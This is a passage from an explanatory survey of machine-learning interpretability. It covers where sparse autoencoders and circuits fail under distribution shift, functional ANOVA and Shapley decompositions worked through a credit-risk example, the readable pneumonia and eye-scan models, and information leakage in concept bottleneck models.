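This is partly because networks tend to learn easy patterns first, and patterns learned first take up more of the activity. A network can also represent a complicated pattern in more ways, which spreads the pattern's signal over many directions. Lampinen and colleagues add that patterns common in the training data also take up more of the activity. This could explain the bracket results, because a direction the network needs for unusual structures may hardly vary on the usual ones.

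### Larger models and trimmed decompositions

Later work has found similar failures in explanations that divide a model into parts. A sparse autoencoder is an added network that rewrites a layer's activity as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary, and it leaves some of the activity out. Lim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Geometry-Adaptive Explainer for Faithful Dictionary-Based Interpretability under Distribution Shift*, argue that new kinds of input, such as text in another language, rotate the directions that a model mainly uses away from those in the dictionary. They measure the mismatch as

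Δ = ‖Π_new − Π_dictionary‖

where Π_new stands for the main directions of activity on the new inputs and Π_dictionary for the main directions that the dictionary covers. If Δ is zero, the two coincide. They prove that, when the main directions stand out clearly from the rest, the avoidable loss of activity is at least proportional to Δ².

Lim and colleagues also offer a repair that rotates the dictionary towards the new directions and then adjusts it. They report that it is at least as faithful as retraining the dictionary on the new data. However, it requires a sample of the new inputs, so it can't help an overseer who hasn't foreseen them. The proof also concerns how much activity is lost, but the easy and hard questions show that a small share of the activity can matter a lot.

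*Line of Sight* (2025) reports a more severe failure with sparse autoencoders in a model that handles both images and text. When the researchers replaced the model's activity at every position with the autoencoder's reconstruction, accuracy on multiple-choice questions fell almost to chance. Replacing it only at the image positions did much less damage. The researchers think the failure probably came from the change of task, because they had trained the autoencoders mainly on image captions with simple instructions, but they did not isolate the cause.

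Circuits can fail in the same way. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, studied three language models, the largest with about 8 billion parameters. They wrote several variants of each task, found a circuit for each variant, and tested whether it also explained the others. In one task, the model reads a list of objects in boxes and must say what a particular box contains. In Qwen2.5-7B, the circuit for questions about the first object scored 0.93 on those questions, where 1 means the circuit fully recovers the model's behaviour and 0 means it recovers none of it. The same circuit scored 0.27 on questions about the eighth object, which a person would see as the same task.

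Each variant's circuit worked on the other variant in only 43 of 136 pairs. In 86 pairs only one of the two circuits transferred, and in 7 neither did. A one-way transfer is weaker evidence of different mechanisms than a failure in both directions, because one mechanism may include the other.

Rai and colleagues also show that testing on a broader mixture of inputs doesn't reveal the problem. A circuit they extracted from Llama-3.1-8B using an equal mixture of additions and box questions scored 0.92 on additions and 0.70 on box questions. But the circuit extracted from additions alone scored −0.17 on box questions, worse than the baseline, and the circuit extracted from box questions alone scored 0.12 on additions. The mixed circuit scored high on both tasks even though it combined parts of two mechanisms.

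Some explanations still hold when the inputs change. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) tested five language models, with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, on a copying task. After a sequence such as A B C D and later A B C, the model has to predict D. The paper found separate circuits for common and rare words, 75 in all. The circuits looked different, but those found for one set of words largely worked on the others. In every model except the smallest, a shared core recovered at least 99 percent of the circuits' performance. The differences seem to come mostly from the search for circuits, which selects among interchangeable connections.

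This fits the results of Rai and colleagues better than it first appears to. Their four tasks included a similar copying task, and all nine of its pairs transferred in both directions. Replacing common words with rare ones doesn't change the copying procedure, but asking about the eighth object instead of the first may require a different one. Friedman and colleagues also found that agreement dropped when the structure of the brackets changed. Judging by how unfamiliar an input looks is therefore not a reliable way to tell whether an explanation still holds.

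Many explanations still lack this kind of test. *Extracting Rule-based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers* (Friedman, Bhaskar and colleagues, 2025) gives readable rules for features in GPT-2 small, an early language model. For example, one rule makes "English" more likely when "speaks" follows the name of a Canadian city. About 100 rules per feature described most features well, though less well in the higher layers. The researchers evaluated the rules on the same kind of text they had used to find the features, so it is unclear whether the rules hold for other text.

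### Using internals to predict behaviour on new inputs

A sufficiently accurate decomposition should help people predict what a model does with unfamiliar inputs. Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025) provide some of the best evidence for this in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*. They worked mainly with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, on tasks where earlier research had identified at least part of the mechanism. In one task, the model decides whether an item's price falls between two limits.

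To check an answer to a new question, the researchers take the value of a key internal variable from the model's run on that question and insert it into runs on familiar questions that the model gets right. If the results match what the known mechanism would produce, the new answer probably came from that mechanism and is more likely to be correct. When the researchers changed the currency in the price task, this method ranked a correct answer above a wrong one about 86 percent of the time, compared with 63 percent for the model's confidence. It was the best method in 8 of 10 tests on shifted inputs.

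The method did less well where researchers only partly knew the mechanism. In an instruction-following task with longer prompts, the model's confidence predicted correctness better, at 93 percent against 86. The method also predicts only whether an answer is correct, not what a wrong answer will be. Huang and colleagues compared it with confidence scores and with classifiers trained on the model's internal activity, but not with a good simplification. That comparison would test whether people need decomposition to predict behaviour on new inputs.

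Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) complicate the claim with another bracket experiment in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* They trained 270 small transformers to classify strings of a single bracket type as valid or invalid. The training strings fitted two rules equally well, one requiring equal numbers of opening and closing brackets and the other also requiring that they nest properly. All the models scored at least 99 percent on strings of the kind used in training. Given strings such as `)(`, which has equal numbers but doesn't nest, some models followed the counting rule and others the nesting rule. A few classified these strings by their first symbol alone.

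Li and colleagues could largely predict which rule a model would follow on new strings by looking at its attention on familiar ones. Models whose attention picked out the places where nesting broke down usually followed the nesting rule. Yet removing one version of this pattern made models follow the rule more closely, so the pattern predicted the rule without helping to carry it out. People can therefore sometimes predict behaviour on new inputs from a pattern that is not part of the mechanism. The researchers could establish what the pattern indicated because they could observe how hundreds of models behaved on the new strings, whereas an overseer usually has only one model.

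Their ablations also support the warning from Friedman and colleagues. Removing the attention patterns lowered accuracy on familiar strings by only 0.6 percent on average, but changed it substantially on unfamiliar ones. The two effects were only weakly correlated (0.24), so a part that seems dispensable on familiar inputs may be essential on others.

Researchers are only beginning to measure how well the internals of strong reasoning models predict behaviour on changed inputs. *AIMO Interpretability Challenge* (Štefánik, Mondorf and colleagues, 2026) proposes a contest built on olympiad mathematics. Entrants receive a problem that a model has solved and must use the model's internals to predict whether it will also solve altered versions, such as the same triangle problem with different side lengths. The organisers tried two simple methods, neither of which divides the model into parts,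 on an 8-billion-parameter model that had ranked among the top three in an earlier contest. A classifier that read the model's internal activity scored about 58 percent, give or take 7.5 points, and one that used signs of the model's confidence while it reasoned scored about 69 percent. Guessing would score 50 percent.

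## A prediction function divided into the effects of its inputs

Functional decomposition expresses a model's output as a sum of terms. It needs only the model's inputs and outputs, as fitting a surrogate does, so researchers can apply it to any kind of model. Unlike a surrogate, the complete sum equals the model's output exactly for every input.

### The complete sum

For a model with two inputs, the sum has four terms:

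f(x₁, x₂) = f₀ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + f₁₂(x₁, x₂)

Here f₀ is a constant, f₁ and f₂ are the effects of each input by itself, and f₁₂ is the interaction between them. With p inputs, the sum has one term for every possible group of inputs:

f(x) = Σ f_S(x_S), over every subset S of {1, …, p}

where x_S stands for the values of the inputs in group S. The empty group gives the constant. Each input is either in a group or not, so there are 2ᵖ groups. A model with 10 inputs has 1 constant, 10 single effects, 45 pairs, 120 triples and 848 terms that involve four or more inputs, or 1,024 in all. Every further input doubles the total, so a model with 22 inputs has more than four million terms.

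A curve can show the effect of a single input and a coloured map can show the effect of a pair, but a term with three or more inputs is hard to draw. According to the review *Interpretable Machine Learning for Survival Analysis*, researchers are often interested only in the constant, the single effects and the pairs.

The terms are also not unique. The textbook chapter *Functional Decomposition* shows this with a deliberately absurd example. For any model with three inputs, someone could define the effect of the first input as twice its value plus the number of shoes the reader owns. They could then set the other single effects and the two-way interactions to zero and define the three-way interaction as the rest of the model's output. The terms would still add up to that output exactly.

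*Achieving interpretable machine learning by functional decomposition of black-box models* (Köhler, Rügamer and Schmid, 2024) gives another example. The function x₁ + x₁x₂ can be divided into a single effect of x₁ and an interaction of x₁x₂, or into a single effect of 0.5x₁ and an interaction of 0.5x₁ + x₁x₂. Both versions are exact, but the single effect of the first input is twice as large in the first version as in the second. A set of terms can therefore add up to the whole model without being a good explanation.

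### How functional ANOVA fixes the terms

Functional ANOVA (analysis of variance) makes the terms unique by requiring each one to contain only what terms with fewer inputs cannot express. *Generalized Functional ANOVA* (Ferrere, Bousquet and colleagues, 2026) traces the idea to 1948 work by the statistician Wassily Hoeffding. Giles Hooker later applied it to machine-learning models.

If the inputs are independent, meaning that the value of one gives no information about the others, each term can be calculated from average outputs. The constant is the model's average output. The effect of an input at a certain value is the average output at that value, minus the constant. The interaction of two inputs is the average output at that pair of values, minus the constant and both single effects. The interaction of a larger group is the average output at that group's values, minus the constant and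 the terms for all smaller groups within it.

Suppose a bank's model uses two yes-or-no inputs to estimate the risk that a borrower will default. Input a is 1 if the borrower missed a payment last year, and input b is 1 if their debts exceed half their yearly income. All four combinations are equally common.

| Missed payment (a) | Large debts (b) | Model's output | Sum without the interaction | Interaction |
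|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.00 | +0.10 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.30 | 0.40 | −0.10 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.20 | 0.30 | −0.10 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.80 | 0.70 | +0.10 |

The average output is 0.35. It is 0.55 among borrowers who missed a payment and 0.15 among the rest, so the effect of a is +0.20 or −0.20. The averages for b are 0.50 and 0.20, so its effect is +0.15 or −0.15. For a borrower with both problems, the average and the two effects add up to 0.35 + 0.20 + 0.15 = 0.70. The model's output is 0.80, and the remaining 0.10 is the interaction between a and b.

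Terms built this way are uncorrelated with one another, so their variances (average squared distances from the mean) add up to the variance of the model's output:

0.20² + 0.15² + 0.10² = 0.0725

Without the interaction, the total is 0.0625, or 86 percent of the variance. Dropping the interaction leaves a constant and two effects, which are easy to remember.

Suppose the bank refuses anyone whose risk is above 0.35. The model gives a borrower with a missed payment and small debts a risk of 0.30, which means approval, but the shortened sum gives 0.40, which means refusal. Under the shortened sum, everyone with a missed payment is refused, while the model refuses only those who also have large debts. An overseer who relied on the shortened sum would therefore wrongly conclude that debts never change the decision. This error can't be seen from the 86 percent, because variance measures how far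 off the outputs are on average, not which side of a cut-off they fall on.

### Dividing an interaction between its inputs

Many explanations give each input a single number, so they have to divide up the interactions somehow. The most common way uses Shapley values, which come from a rule in game theory for sharing a group's winnings among its members. Ferrere and colleagues express them in terms of functional ANOVA. Each input receives its own effect plus an equal share of every interaction it belongs to:

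φᵢ(x) = Σ f_S(x_S) / |S|, over every group S that contains input i

where |S| is the number of inputs in the group. For the borrower with both problems, the missed payment receives 0.20 + 0.05 = 0.25 and the debts receive 0.15 + 0.05 = 0.20. Together these make 0.45, which is exactly the difference between the model's output of 0.80 and the average of 0.35. SHAP, one of the methods that Sullivan assessed, estimates shares of this kind.

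The shares are exact for this borrower, but another borrower's shares can differ. For a borrower with a missed payment and small debts, the interaction is negative, and the share of the missed payment falls from 0.25 to 0.15. The shares can also mislead someone who wants to change the decision. If a refused borrower paid off their debts, the model's output would fall from 0.80 to 0.30, and the bank would approve the loan. But a borrower who learns that their debts contributed 0.20 might expect the risk to fall only to 0.60, which is still far too high for approval. A Shapley value describes how far an input moved the output from the average, and people can easily misread it as the effect of changing that input.

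### Correlated inputs

The effects depend on the population as well as on the model. Suppose a model multiplies two inputs, x₁x₂. If both are always positive, as in an example from *Functional Decomposition*, raising x₁ always raises the output, so x₁ has an effect of its own. *Considerations When Learning Additive Explanations for Black-Box Models* (Tan, Hooker and colleagues, 2023) includes the same product in a test function, but with inputs spread evenly from −1 to 1. Raising x₁ then raises the product when x₂ is positive and lowers it when x₂ is negative. These changes cancel out on average, so the product adds nothing to the single effect of either input. If the model were only this product, both effect curves would be flat, and a reader would conclude that neither input mattered.

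Correlation between the inputs causes more trouble. Suppose the bank's model stays the same, but most borrowers now have either both a missed payment and large debts or neither. These two combinations have a probability of 0.4 each, and the other two 0.1 each. The average output among people with a missed payment rises from 0.55 to 0.70 because most of them now also have large debts, so the average includes much of the effect of debts.

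One common method, partial dependence, breaks the correlation by setting a to 1 for every borrower, leaving their debts as they are, and averaging the outputs. Half the borrowers have large debts, so the result is 0.55 again. But this creates many borrowers with a missed payment and small debts, who are rare in reality. If the inputs are strongly correlated, some of the invented cases may be unlike anything in the training data, and the model's output for them may mean very little.

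Tan and colleagues showed how correlated inputs affect explanations of a real network. Their data recorded bicycle rentals along with the temperature and the "feeling" temperature, and the two temperatures had a correlation of 0.988. They doubled the number of rentals at temperatures between 15 and 18, left the feeling temperature unchanged, and retrained the network. The explanation then showed a bump in the curves for both temperatures. The second bump isn't necessarily an error, because the two inputs carry nearly the same information and the network may well have used both, but neither curve should be interpreted without the other.

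Hooker's generalised functional ANOVA (2007) allows for correlated inputs. It requires each term to be uncorrelated only with the terms for smaller groups of inputs within its own group, and it gives common combinations of input values more weight. In the bank example with correlated inputs, the constant becomes 0.41 and the single effects remain ±0.20 and ±0.15. The interaction becomes +0.04 for the two common combinations and −0.16 for the two rare ones.

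Dropping the interaction now keeps 94 percent of the variance, more than before, but it reverses the decision for both rare combinations. The model outputs 0.30 and 0.20 for them, while the sum without the interaction gives 0.46 and 0.36. With two yes-or-no inputs, the interaction is always largest for the rarest combination. The simplified attention in the bracket-matching network had a similar weakness, since it matched the original best on the kinds of string used to fit it.

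Ferrere and colleagues extended this inverse weighting to continuous inputs. They proved that the terms are unique and stable if no combination of values within the inputs' ranges is vanishingly rare. Inputs as closely related as the two temperatures could easily violate that condition.

*Visualizing the Effects of Predictor Variables in Black Box Supervised Learning Models* (Apley and Zhu, 2016) avoids unlikely combinations in another way, with accumulated local effects (ALE). The method divides an input's range into short intervals. For the real cases in each interval, it measures how much the output changes when that input moves from one end of the interval to the other while the rest stay the same. It then averages the changes within each interval and adds up the averages along the range. It handles interactions similarly, subtracting the effects of smaller groups of inputs, and all the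 terms add up to the original function.

ALE also has a drawback. Köhler and colleagues cite Ulrike Grömping's finding that ALE plots do not generally show straight lines for a linear model, even though the model's effects are straight lines by definition. The choice between these methods depends partly on the question. The average of 0.70 may suit an auditor who wants to know how the model treats people with missed payments. An engineer who wants to know what the missed payment itself contributes may prefer 0.55.

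### Stream health in the Chesapeake Bay

In the published version of the 2024 paper, Köhler, Rügamer and colleagues (2025) applied functional decomposition to a random forest that predicts the biological quality of streams feeding the Chesapeake Bay in the eastern United States. Quality is scored from 0 to 100, based on the small animals that live on a stream's bed. The model predicts this score from data on climate, land use and the surrounding watershed. Officials could use the model to estimate the condition of streams that nobody has surveyed or to plan for changes in land use.

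The method requires what its inventors call stacked orthogonality. For every k, the sum of all terms with k inputs must be uncorrelated with the sum of all terms with fewer inputs. Generalised functional ANOVA imposes its condition on each group separately, which leads to a large system of equations. Stacked orthogonality imposes one condition for each k and is easier to compute.

The researchers first run the model on a set of inputs and record its outputs. They then fit a neural additive model, which has a separate small network for each term and adds up their results. They keep fitting it until the sum matches the recorded outputs almost perfectly. Finally, they take the largest interaction, find the part that smaller terms could express, and move it into those terms. They repeat this at each level until they reach the single effects.

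The variance of the output then divides neatly by level:

I_k = variance of the sum of all k-input terms / variance of the model's output

Schmid, Köhler and colleagues (2026) reported in a talk on the paper that I₁ was 0.908 for the stream model. The single effects, such as the curves for forest cover and rainfall, therefore captured about 91 percent of the variance in the model's predictions. That is a good result for a random forest, which can contain many kinds of interactions. But the remaining 9 percent of the variance corresponds to a typical error of about 30 percent of the predictions' standard deviation (the square root of 0.092 is about 0.30). If the model's scores typically lie 10 points from their average, predictions from the single effects alone typically differ from those scores by about 3 points.

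Köhler and colleagues describe the results for the streams as plausible. This is weak evidence, because a wrong explanation can also agree with what ecologists expect. The 2024 version includes a stronger test on three artificial functions with ten inputs each, whose true terms the researchers knew. The method recovered the single effects well, though it tended to smooth out sharp bends. With 2,000 data points, the single effects captured 51 percent of the variance in one function, 92 percent in another and 98 percent in the third. In the first function, pairs of inputs accounted for another 41 percent. The high figure for the streams applies only to that model, and other models may be much less additive.

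Köhler and colleagues write that their approach replaces the prediction function with "a surrogate model consisting of simpler subfunctions". This is accurate, because the terms belong to the neural additive model and not to the random forest. The two models match almost perfectly on the recorded inputs, but the match needs checking on other inputs, as with any surrogate. The method also works only with fairly few inputs. For larger models, the researchers suggest choosing the effects of interest and putting all the others into the largest interaction. The sum stays exact because this one unreadable term contains everything that the readable ones leave out, much as in the example with the shoes.

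The 2024 version also overstates what the method does by saying that it explains the "inner workings" of a model. The method uses only inputs and outputs, so dividing the output into parts does not ensure that the explanation is faithful to the model's mechanism. Olah's toy network and a replacement that gave the same outputs by another mechanism would receive identical terms.

### Additive explanations of neural networks

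In *Learning Global Additive Explanations for Neural Nets Using Model Distillation*, Tan, Caruana and colleagues (2018) train an additive model, with one curve per input, to reproduce a neural network's outputs, much as Frosst and Hinton trained a tree. This produces a readable sum without first computing the complete one. If the network contains interactions, the curves include only the part of them that single effects can express.

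The researchers tested this on five datasets, using networks with two layers of 512 units. One dataset held about 42,500 loans from an online lender, with 22 inputs for each. The additive model's curves reproduced the network's loan scores with a typical error of 1.7. Three other methods that describe the whole network with one curve per input had errors of 3.9 (partial dependence), 4.8 (averaged Shapley values) and 5.9 (a method based on gradients). The additive model's lower error is unsurprising, because it was the only one trained to match the network. The loans were also its most favourable case. For bicycle rentals its error was 0.92, against 0.94 for partial dependence.

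The explanation with the lowest error also isn't necessarily faithful. For loans, its error in predicting the network's output was almost as large as the network's error in predicting the true scores, which was 1.9. For bicycle rentals, the explanation's error was more than twice the network's.

Shapley values did much better when used for single cases, as intended. Adding up the values for each loan predicted the true scores with an error of 1.99, about as well as the network. Averaging them into one curve per input raised the error to 5.10, because an input's Shapley value depends on the other inputs, which a single curve cannot show.

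The curves still helped find a fault. In a credit-scoring dataset, 16 inputs were each supposed to push the score in only one direction. The simplified explanation showed that 15 did, but that the number of months since the applicant's most recent account had the opposite effect from the one expected. Tan and colleagues confirmed the fault in the network itself by changing only that input, without looking at any of the network's units. The output rose for 70 percent of applicants when it should have fallen.

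The 2023 version, published in the journal *Machine Learning*, compares these curves with decision trees that also imitate the networks. It measures each explanation's accuracy in predicting the real outcomes, not its fidelity to the networks. For bicycle rentals, the tree's error was 0.60 and the curves' was 0.98. Adding pairs of inputs reduced the curves' error to 0.60, probably because rush hour matters mainly on working days. For loans, the curves' error was 2.35 and the tree's was 2.66, and adding pairs reduced the curves' error to 2.13. Tan and colleagues conclude that explanations with interactions tend to be more accurate, but the trees beat the curves without pairs on only two of the five datasets.

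They also tested how well people could use the explanations. The 50 participants were doctoral students in technical fields or graduates who had taken a course in machine learning, and each saw one explanation of the bicycle network. In the main comparison, about a dozen people saw curves for five inputs and about a dozen saw a tree four levels deep, which was about as accurate. Of those who saw the curves, 75 percent noticed that demand peaked in the morning and late afternoon, and 45 percent ranked all five inputs correctly. Nobody who saw the tree did either. A third of the people with curves (about four) found a mix-up in the data that made demand look low in spring and high in winter, compared with 8 percent (about one) of those with the tree.

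Trees were better for another task. When both explanations used only two inputs, everyone with the small tree could work out how the prediction would change if the temperature rose from 15 to 20 at eleven o'clock, but only 14 percent of people with the two curves could. A small tree gives the new prediction directly, whereas a curve requires reading two values off a chart and subtracting.

The researchers took the correct ranking of the inputs from the curves and the tree, so the ranking task tested how well people read the explanations, not how well they understood the network.

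### Exact or readable

A model with p yes-or-no inputs has 2ᵖ combinations of input values, and its complete functional decomposition has as many terms. The complete sum is therefore no shorter than a table of the model's outputs for every combination. The bank's model, for example, had four outputs and four terms: a constant, two single effects and an interaction. Functional ANOVA rearranges the same information so that, with luck, most of it lies in a few simple terms and the rest are small enough to ignore.

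Ferrere and colleagues report that the effects of single inputs and pairs of inputs were often enough to capture most of the variance across the datasets and models they tried. But *Beyond Additive Decompositions* (2026) points out that complex models may be accurate because they don't have to be sums of simple terms, which also makes them hard to explain faithfully with such sums. Researchers can avoid this problem by training an additive model in the first place, though it may be less accurate.

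Another option is to state how much the readable part omits. The software package described in *midr* (2025) chooses the simple terms that minimise the "uninterpreted variation ratio", which measures the variation they fail to capture. An overseer who sees a large ratio knows not to rely on the curves. A small ratio is less informative. The bank's shortened sum missed only 6 percent of the variance among correlated borrowers but still got both rare combinations wrong, so the overseer also needs to know which cases the omitted terms affect.

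The complete sum allows a correction that curves alone do not. *Unifying local and global model explanations by functional decomposition* proposes reducing bias by deleting every term that includes a protected input, such as a person's sex. This removes the input's interactions along with its own effect. Deleting only its curve would leave the interactions, so the model could still treat men and women with the same debts differently. The paper adds that calculating the decomposition exactly is feasible only for models whose terms each involve few inputs, or for collections of such models. The method gives some support to the view that people need decomposition to correct a model, but only for models that are already fairly simple in this sense.

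For most other models, the complete sum is exact but far too long to read. People can shorten it by leaving out terms, but the result is a simplification, like a pruned graph of a language model's steps, and it needs checking on rare inputs and on cases close to the cut-off.

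## Models built from readable parts: pneumonia risk, eye scans and a sparse language model

Some researchers restrict a model before or during training so that it consists of parts a person can read, and explanations of it don't have to be shortened to leave out unreadable terms. They have limited how the inputs may combine, what one stage of a system may pass to the next, and how many connections a network may have.

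### A pneumonia model that doctors can edit

In the mid-1990s, researchers in a large project compared ways of predicting which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others as outpatients. Neural networks were the most accurate. On one set of patients, a neural network had an AUC of 0.86, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression, a linear model that turns its total into a probability. AUC is the chance that a model gives a higher risk to a random patient who died than to a random patient who survived, so guessing scores 0.5. The researchers still chose logistic regression for use on real patients.

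The reason was a rule that another program had learned from the project's data: patients with asthma were less likely to die of pneumonia. This was true in the records because hospitals usually sent asthmatic patients straight to intensive care, which greatly reduced their risk of dying. But a model that relied on the pattern to decide who needed a hospital bed might have sent asthmatic patients home.

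The researchers assumed that the neural network had learned the same pattern. They knew how to repair it, for instance by removing the asthma input, but they worried more about faults they had not found (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015, *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*). If pregnant women also received more aggressive treatment, for example, the network might have learned that pregnancy lowers the risk.

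Caruana and colleagues reanalysed data from 14,199 of these patients using a model that adds together readable terms. The terms are one curve for each of 46 inputs and a coloured map for each of 10 of the 1,035 possible pairs of inputs. The training program fits the curves first, ranks the pairs by how well they account for the remaining error, and keeps as many as improve predictions for patients not used in training. The researchers also built a larger model of the same type to predict which patients would return to hospital within 30 days.

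| Model | AUC, pneumonia deaths | AUC, return within 30 days |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.843 | 0.752 |
| Curves only | 0.854 | 0.780 |
| Curves and pairs | 0.858 | 0.783 |
| Random forest | 0.846 | 0.767 |
| Boosted trees | 0.849 | 0.784 |

The readable model was at least as accurate on pneumonia as the two collections of trees. The comparison did not include the neural network from the 1990s, which had scored about 0.02 higher than logistic regression on these patients. That margin would put the network at about 0.86, roughly level with the readable model.

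Each term adds to or subtracts from a patient's risk score, and the model converts the total into a probability:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−score))

A patient with a score of −2.2 has a 10 percent risk of death, close to the average in the data. A fever above 41.5°C adds at least one point to the score, which would raise that patient's risk to 23 percent or more.

The term for asthma lowered the predicted risk, as the rule had in the 1990s. A doctor can delete that term or redraw it so that asthma raises the predicted risk, without changing any other term. Each term averages zero across the training patients, so deleting one does not change their average score.

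Editing the model is easy, but choosing the right edit takes medical knowledge. Deleting the asthma term makes asthma neutral in the model, but asthmatics who are not hospitalized are at much higher risk. The records can't be used to estimate how much higher, because most of the asthmatics in them received intensive care. Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also lowered the predicted risk, and Caruana and colleagues suspect that these patients also received earlier or more aggressive care. Removing the asthma input and retraining could make matters worse, since the model might then assign part of asthma's effect to correlated inputs such as chronic lung disease.

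The heart-rate curve also exposed an oddity in the data. It was flat between 40 and 120 beats per minute because the data contained no patients in that range. Someone had apparently recorded all normal heart rates as zero. Caruana and colleagues warn against reading any of the curves as evidence of cause and effect, since a bump may come from a correlated input or an unmeasured factor.

The hospital-return model is much harder to check because it has 3,956 inputs and more than 4,000 terms, too many for anyone to examine. Caruana and colleagues sort the terms by how much they raise or lower one patient's risk, and usually fewer than 100 matter. For a patient with a 93 percent chance of returning, one of the most important terms was the number of hospital stays in the previous year, which was 19. A doctor can check a prediction this way, but a fault like the one with asthma could go unnoticed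 among the thousands of terms that affect only other patients' predictions.

The asthma case gives limited support to the claim that people need decomposition to correct a model. Separate terms made the repair simple, but the researchers could have repaired the neural network without dividing it. They had also first learned of the fault from a simpler model trained on similar data. Decomposition mainly helped them look for faults they did not already know about.

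Later work has tried to make models like the pneumonia model easier to read. *Interpretability-by-Design with Accurate Locally Additive Models and Conditional Feature Effects* (2026) points out that using pairs of inputs spreads an input's effect over several pictures. To find the effect of the hour in one model of bicycle rentals, a reader has to combine a curve with seven maps. The paper instead gives an input several curves and a rule for choosing among them, such as one curve for working days and another for days off. On the bicycle data, this closed 83 percent of the accuracy gap between curves alone and curves with pairs. In a study, 25 participants answered questions more accurately from these curves than from the maps.

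### An eye-scan system with a readable map in the middle

A curve for each input is useful only if people can understand what the inputs mean, and a single point in a medical scan means little to them. De Fauw, Ledsam and colleagues (2018), at the AI company DeepMind, Moorfields Eye Hospital in London and University College London, worked with three-dimensional scans of the retina. In *Clinically applicable deep learning for diagnosis and referral in retinal disease*, they put the readable part in the middle of their system rather than at its inputs.

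One network turns the scan into a map that gives every point one of 15 labels for healthy tissue, signs of disease or flaws in the image. A second network uses the map to recommend an urgent, semi-urgent or routine referral, or observation only. It also estimates the probability of several diseases. A doctor can compare the map with the scan before considering the recommendation.

The researchers trained the first network on 877 scans, labelling about three of the 128 slices in each by hand. They then used it to map 14,884 more scans and trained the second network on those maps and the correct referrals. The system uses five copies of each network, because several copies together make fewer mistakes than one.

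They tested the system on 997 new patients, using later medical records to establish the right referral for each. The system chose the wrong referral for 5.5 percent of patients. The two best retina specialists, working from the scans alone, were wrong for 6.7 and 6.8 percent, but their difference from the system was small enough to be due to chance. The system did significantly better than the other six experts. When the experts could also see a photograph of the eye and the patient's notes, five of the eight performed about as well as the system. The system never recommended observation only for a patient who needed an urgent referral.

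De Fauw and colleagues also trained a network to choose a referral from the scan without first making a map. A group of five such networks also had an error rate of 5.5 percent, so requiring a readable map did not measurably reduce accuracy.

The map helped the researchers adapt the system to the hospital's other main type of scanner, whose images looked different. The original system was wrong on 46.6 percent of 116 patients scanned with that machine. The maps showed that the errors came from the first network, which had labelled unfamiliar patterns as extra layers of the retina and whose five copies produced very different maps of the same eye. The researchers labelled parts of 152 scans from the new machine and retrained only the first network. The error rate fell to 3.4 percent, or four patients, while five specialists with access to the notes made between two and four errors each. The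 second network needed no new examples, because a tissue map means the same thing whichever machine made the scan.

This is good evidence that dividing a system into stages can help people repair it for a new kind of input. Someone with a surrogate for the whole system could have seen that the referrals were wrong, but would have found it harder to tell whether the fault lay in reading the scan or judging the disease. The repair still required new labelled scans, though on a third type of scanner, retraining with only six reduced the error rate from 16.4 to 9.8 percent.

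A doctor can see the tissue map that the first network passes to the second, but not how the first network produced it or how the second used it to reach a recommendation. The map also limits the information available to the second network. De Fauw and colleagues note that one label per point may leave out information needed for other diagnoses, and suggest adding further labels or measurements for conditions such as glaucoma.

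In work at Moorfields after the 2018 results, *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate Clinical Trial Recruitment in Age-Related Macular Degeneration* used the two-stage system on scans from the hospital's records to identify patients who might be suitable for a trial.

### When a part carries more than its label

A readable middle stage is useful only if its contents match their labels. Researchers have studied this problem most closely in concept bottleneck models, where one network scores an input for named concepts and a second uses those scores to make the prediction. To identify a bird, for instance, the first network might score "black wings" and "medium-sized", and the second would name the species.

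People can also correct the concepts. A radiologist who sees bone spurs on an X-ray can set that concept to "present", and the model will update its diagnosis. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) notes that such corrections also test the model, because good corrections should improve its predictions if it uses the concepts properly.

Leakage occurs when a concept score carries information not described by its label. Suppose a model scores how "young" a person looks. A reader would take scores of 0.91 and 0.93 to both mean "young", but training may have produced 0.91 mostly for women and 0.93 mostly for men. A second network that predicts sex can then use the difference. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) gives a similar example, in which the score for "young" encodes the name of a basketball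 team and helps the model classify the person as male. An overseer would think the prediction was based on age when the model was relying on the team.

Formally, a concept leaks information about the prediction when

I(Ĉ; Y) > I(C; Y)

where C is the concept's true value, Ĉ is the model's representation of it and Y is the correct answer. I measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about the other. A concept can also leak information about another concept, as when the score for "black wings" partly reveals the bird's size.

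Leakage is hard to notice because the concepts and predictions can both be accurate. *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) tests for it by shuffling the concept labels among the training images, so that a picture of a sparrow might get the labels of a gull. The shuffled labels are useless for predicting the answer, so if a model retrained on them still beats chance, its concept scores must contain other information. One existing design leaked strongly in the paper's tests because it used continuous concept scores, while the paper's new design showed no sign of leakage.

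*Measuring What Matters* (2026) tested four designs on a measure where zero means no leakage about the prediction. The basic concept bottleneck scored 0.05, and two more elaborate designs scored about 0.10 and 0.11. The fourth scored only 0.002, but this was because it predicted from the image instead of the concepts, so a low leakage score can hide a worse problem. In both comparisons, some designs leaked much more than others, but neither covers enough designs or data to show how common leakage is in practice. *Measuring What Matters* also trained each design only once.

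Espinosa Zarlenga argues that some leakage is desirable because lists of concepts are usually incomplete. A model with no concept for scales will struggle to recognise reptiles unless information about scales reaches the prediction some other way. A model with leakage can still respond well to corrections if it is also trained to predict accurately when people have supplied all the concepts. Espinosa Zarlenga adds that with an incomplete list, even a model without leakage can't fully explain its predictions.

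That last point seems too strong. If the second network uses only the stated values of the concepts, those values determine its prediction, even if the prediction is poor. They omit facts about the animal, but they include everything the second network used. Leakage may be acceptable if it makes the model more accurate, but an overseer who reads the concepts needs to know that the model also used other information.

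The eye-scan system is less prone to leakage than many concept bottlenecks. De Fauw and colleagues trained the first network on hand-labelled maps, not on referrals, so training did not reward it for encoding extra clues about the referral in the map. Each point on the map also has one label instead of a continuous score.

### A language model with most of its connections removed

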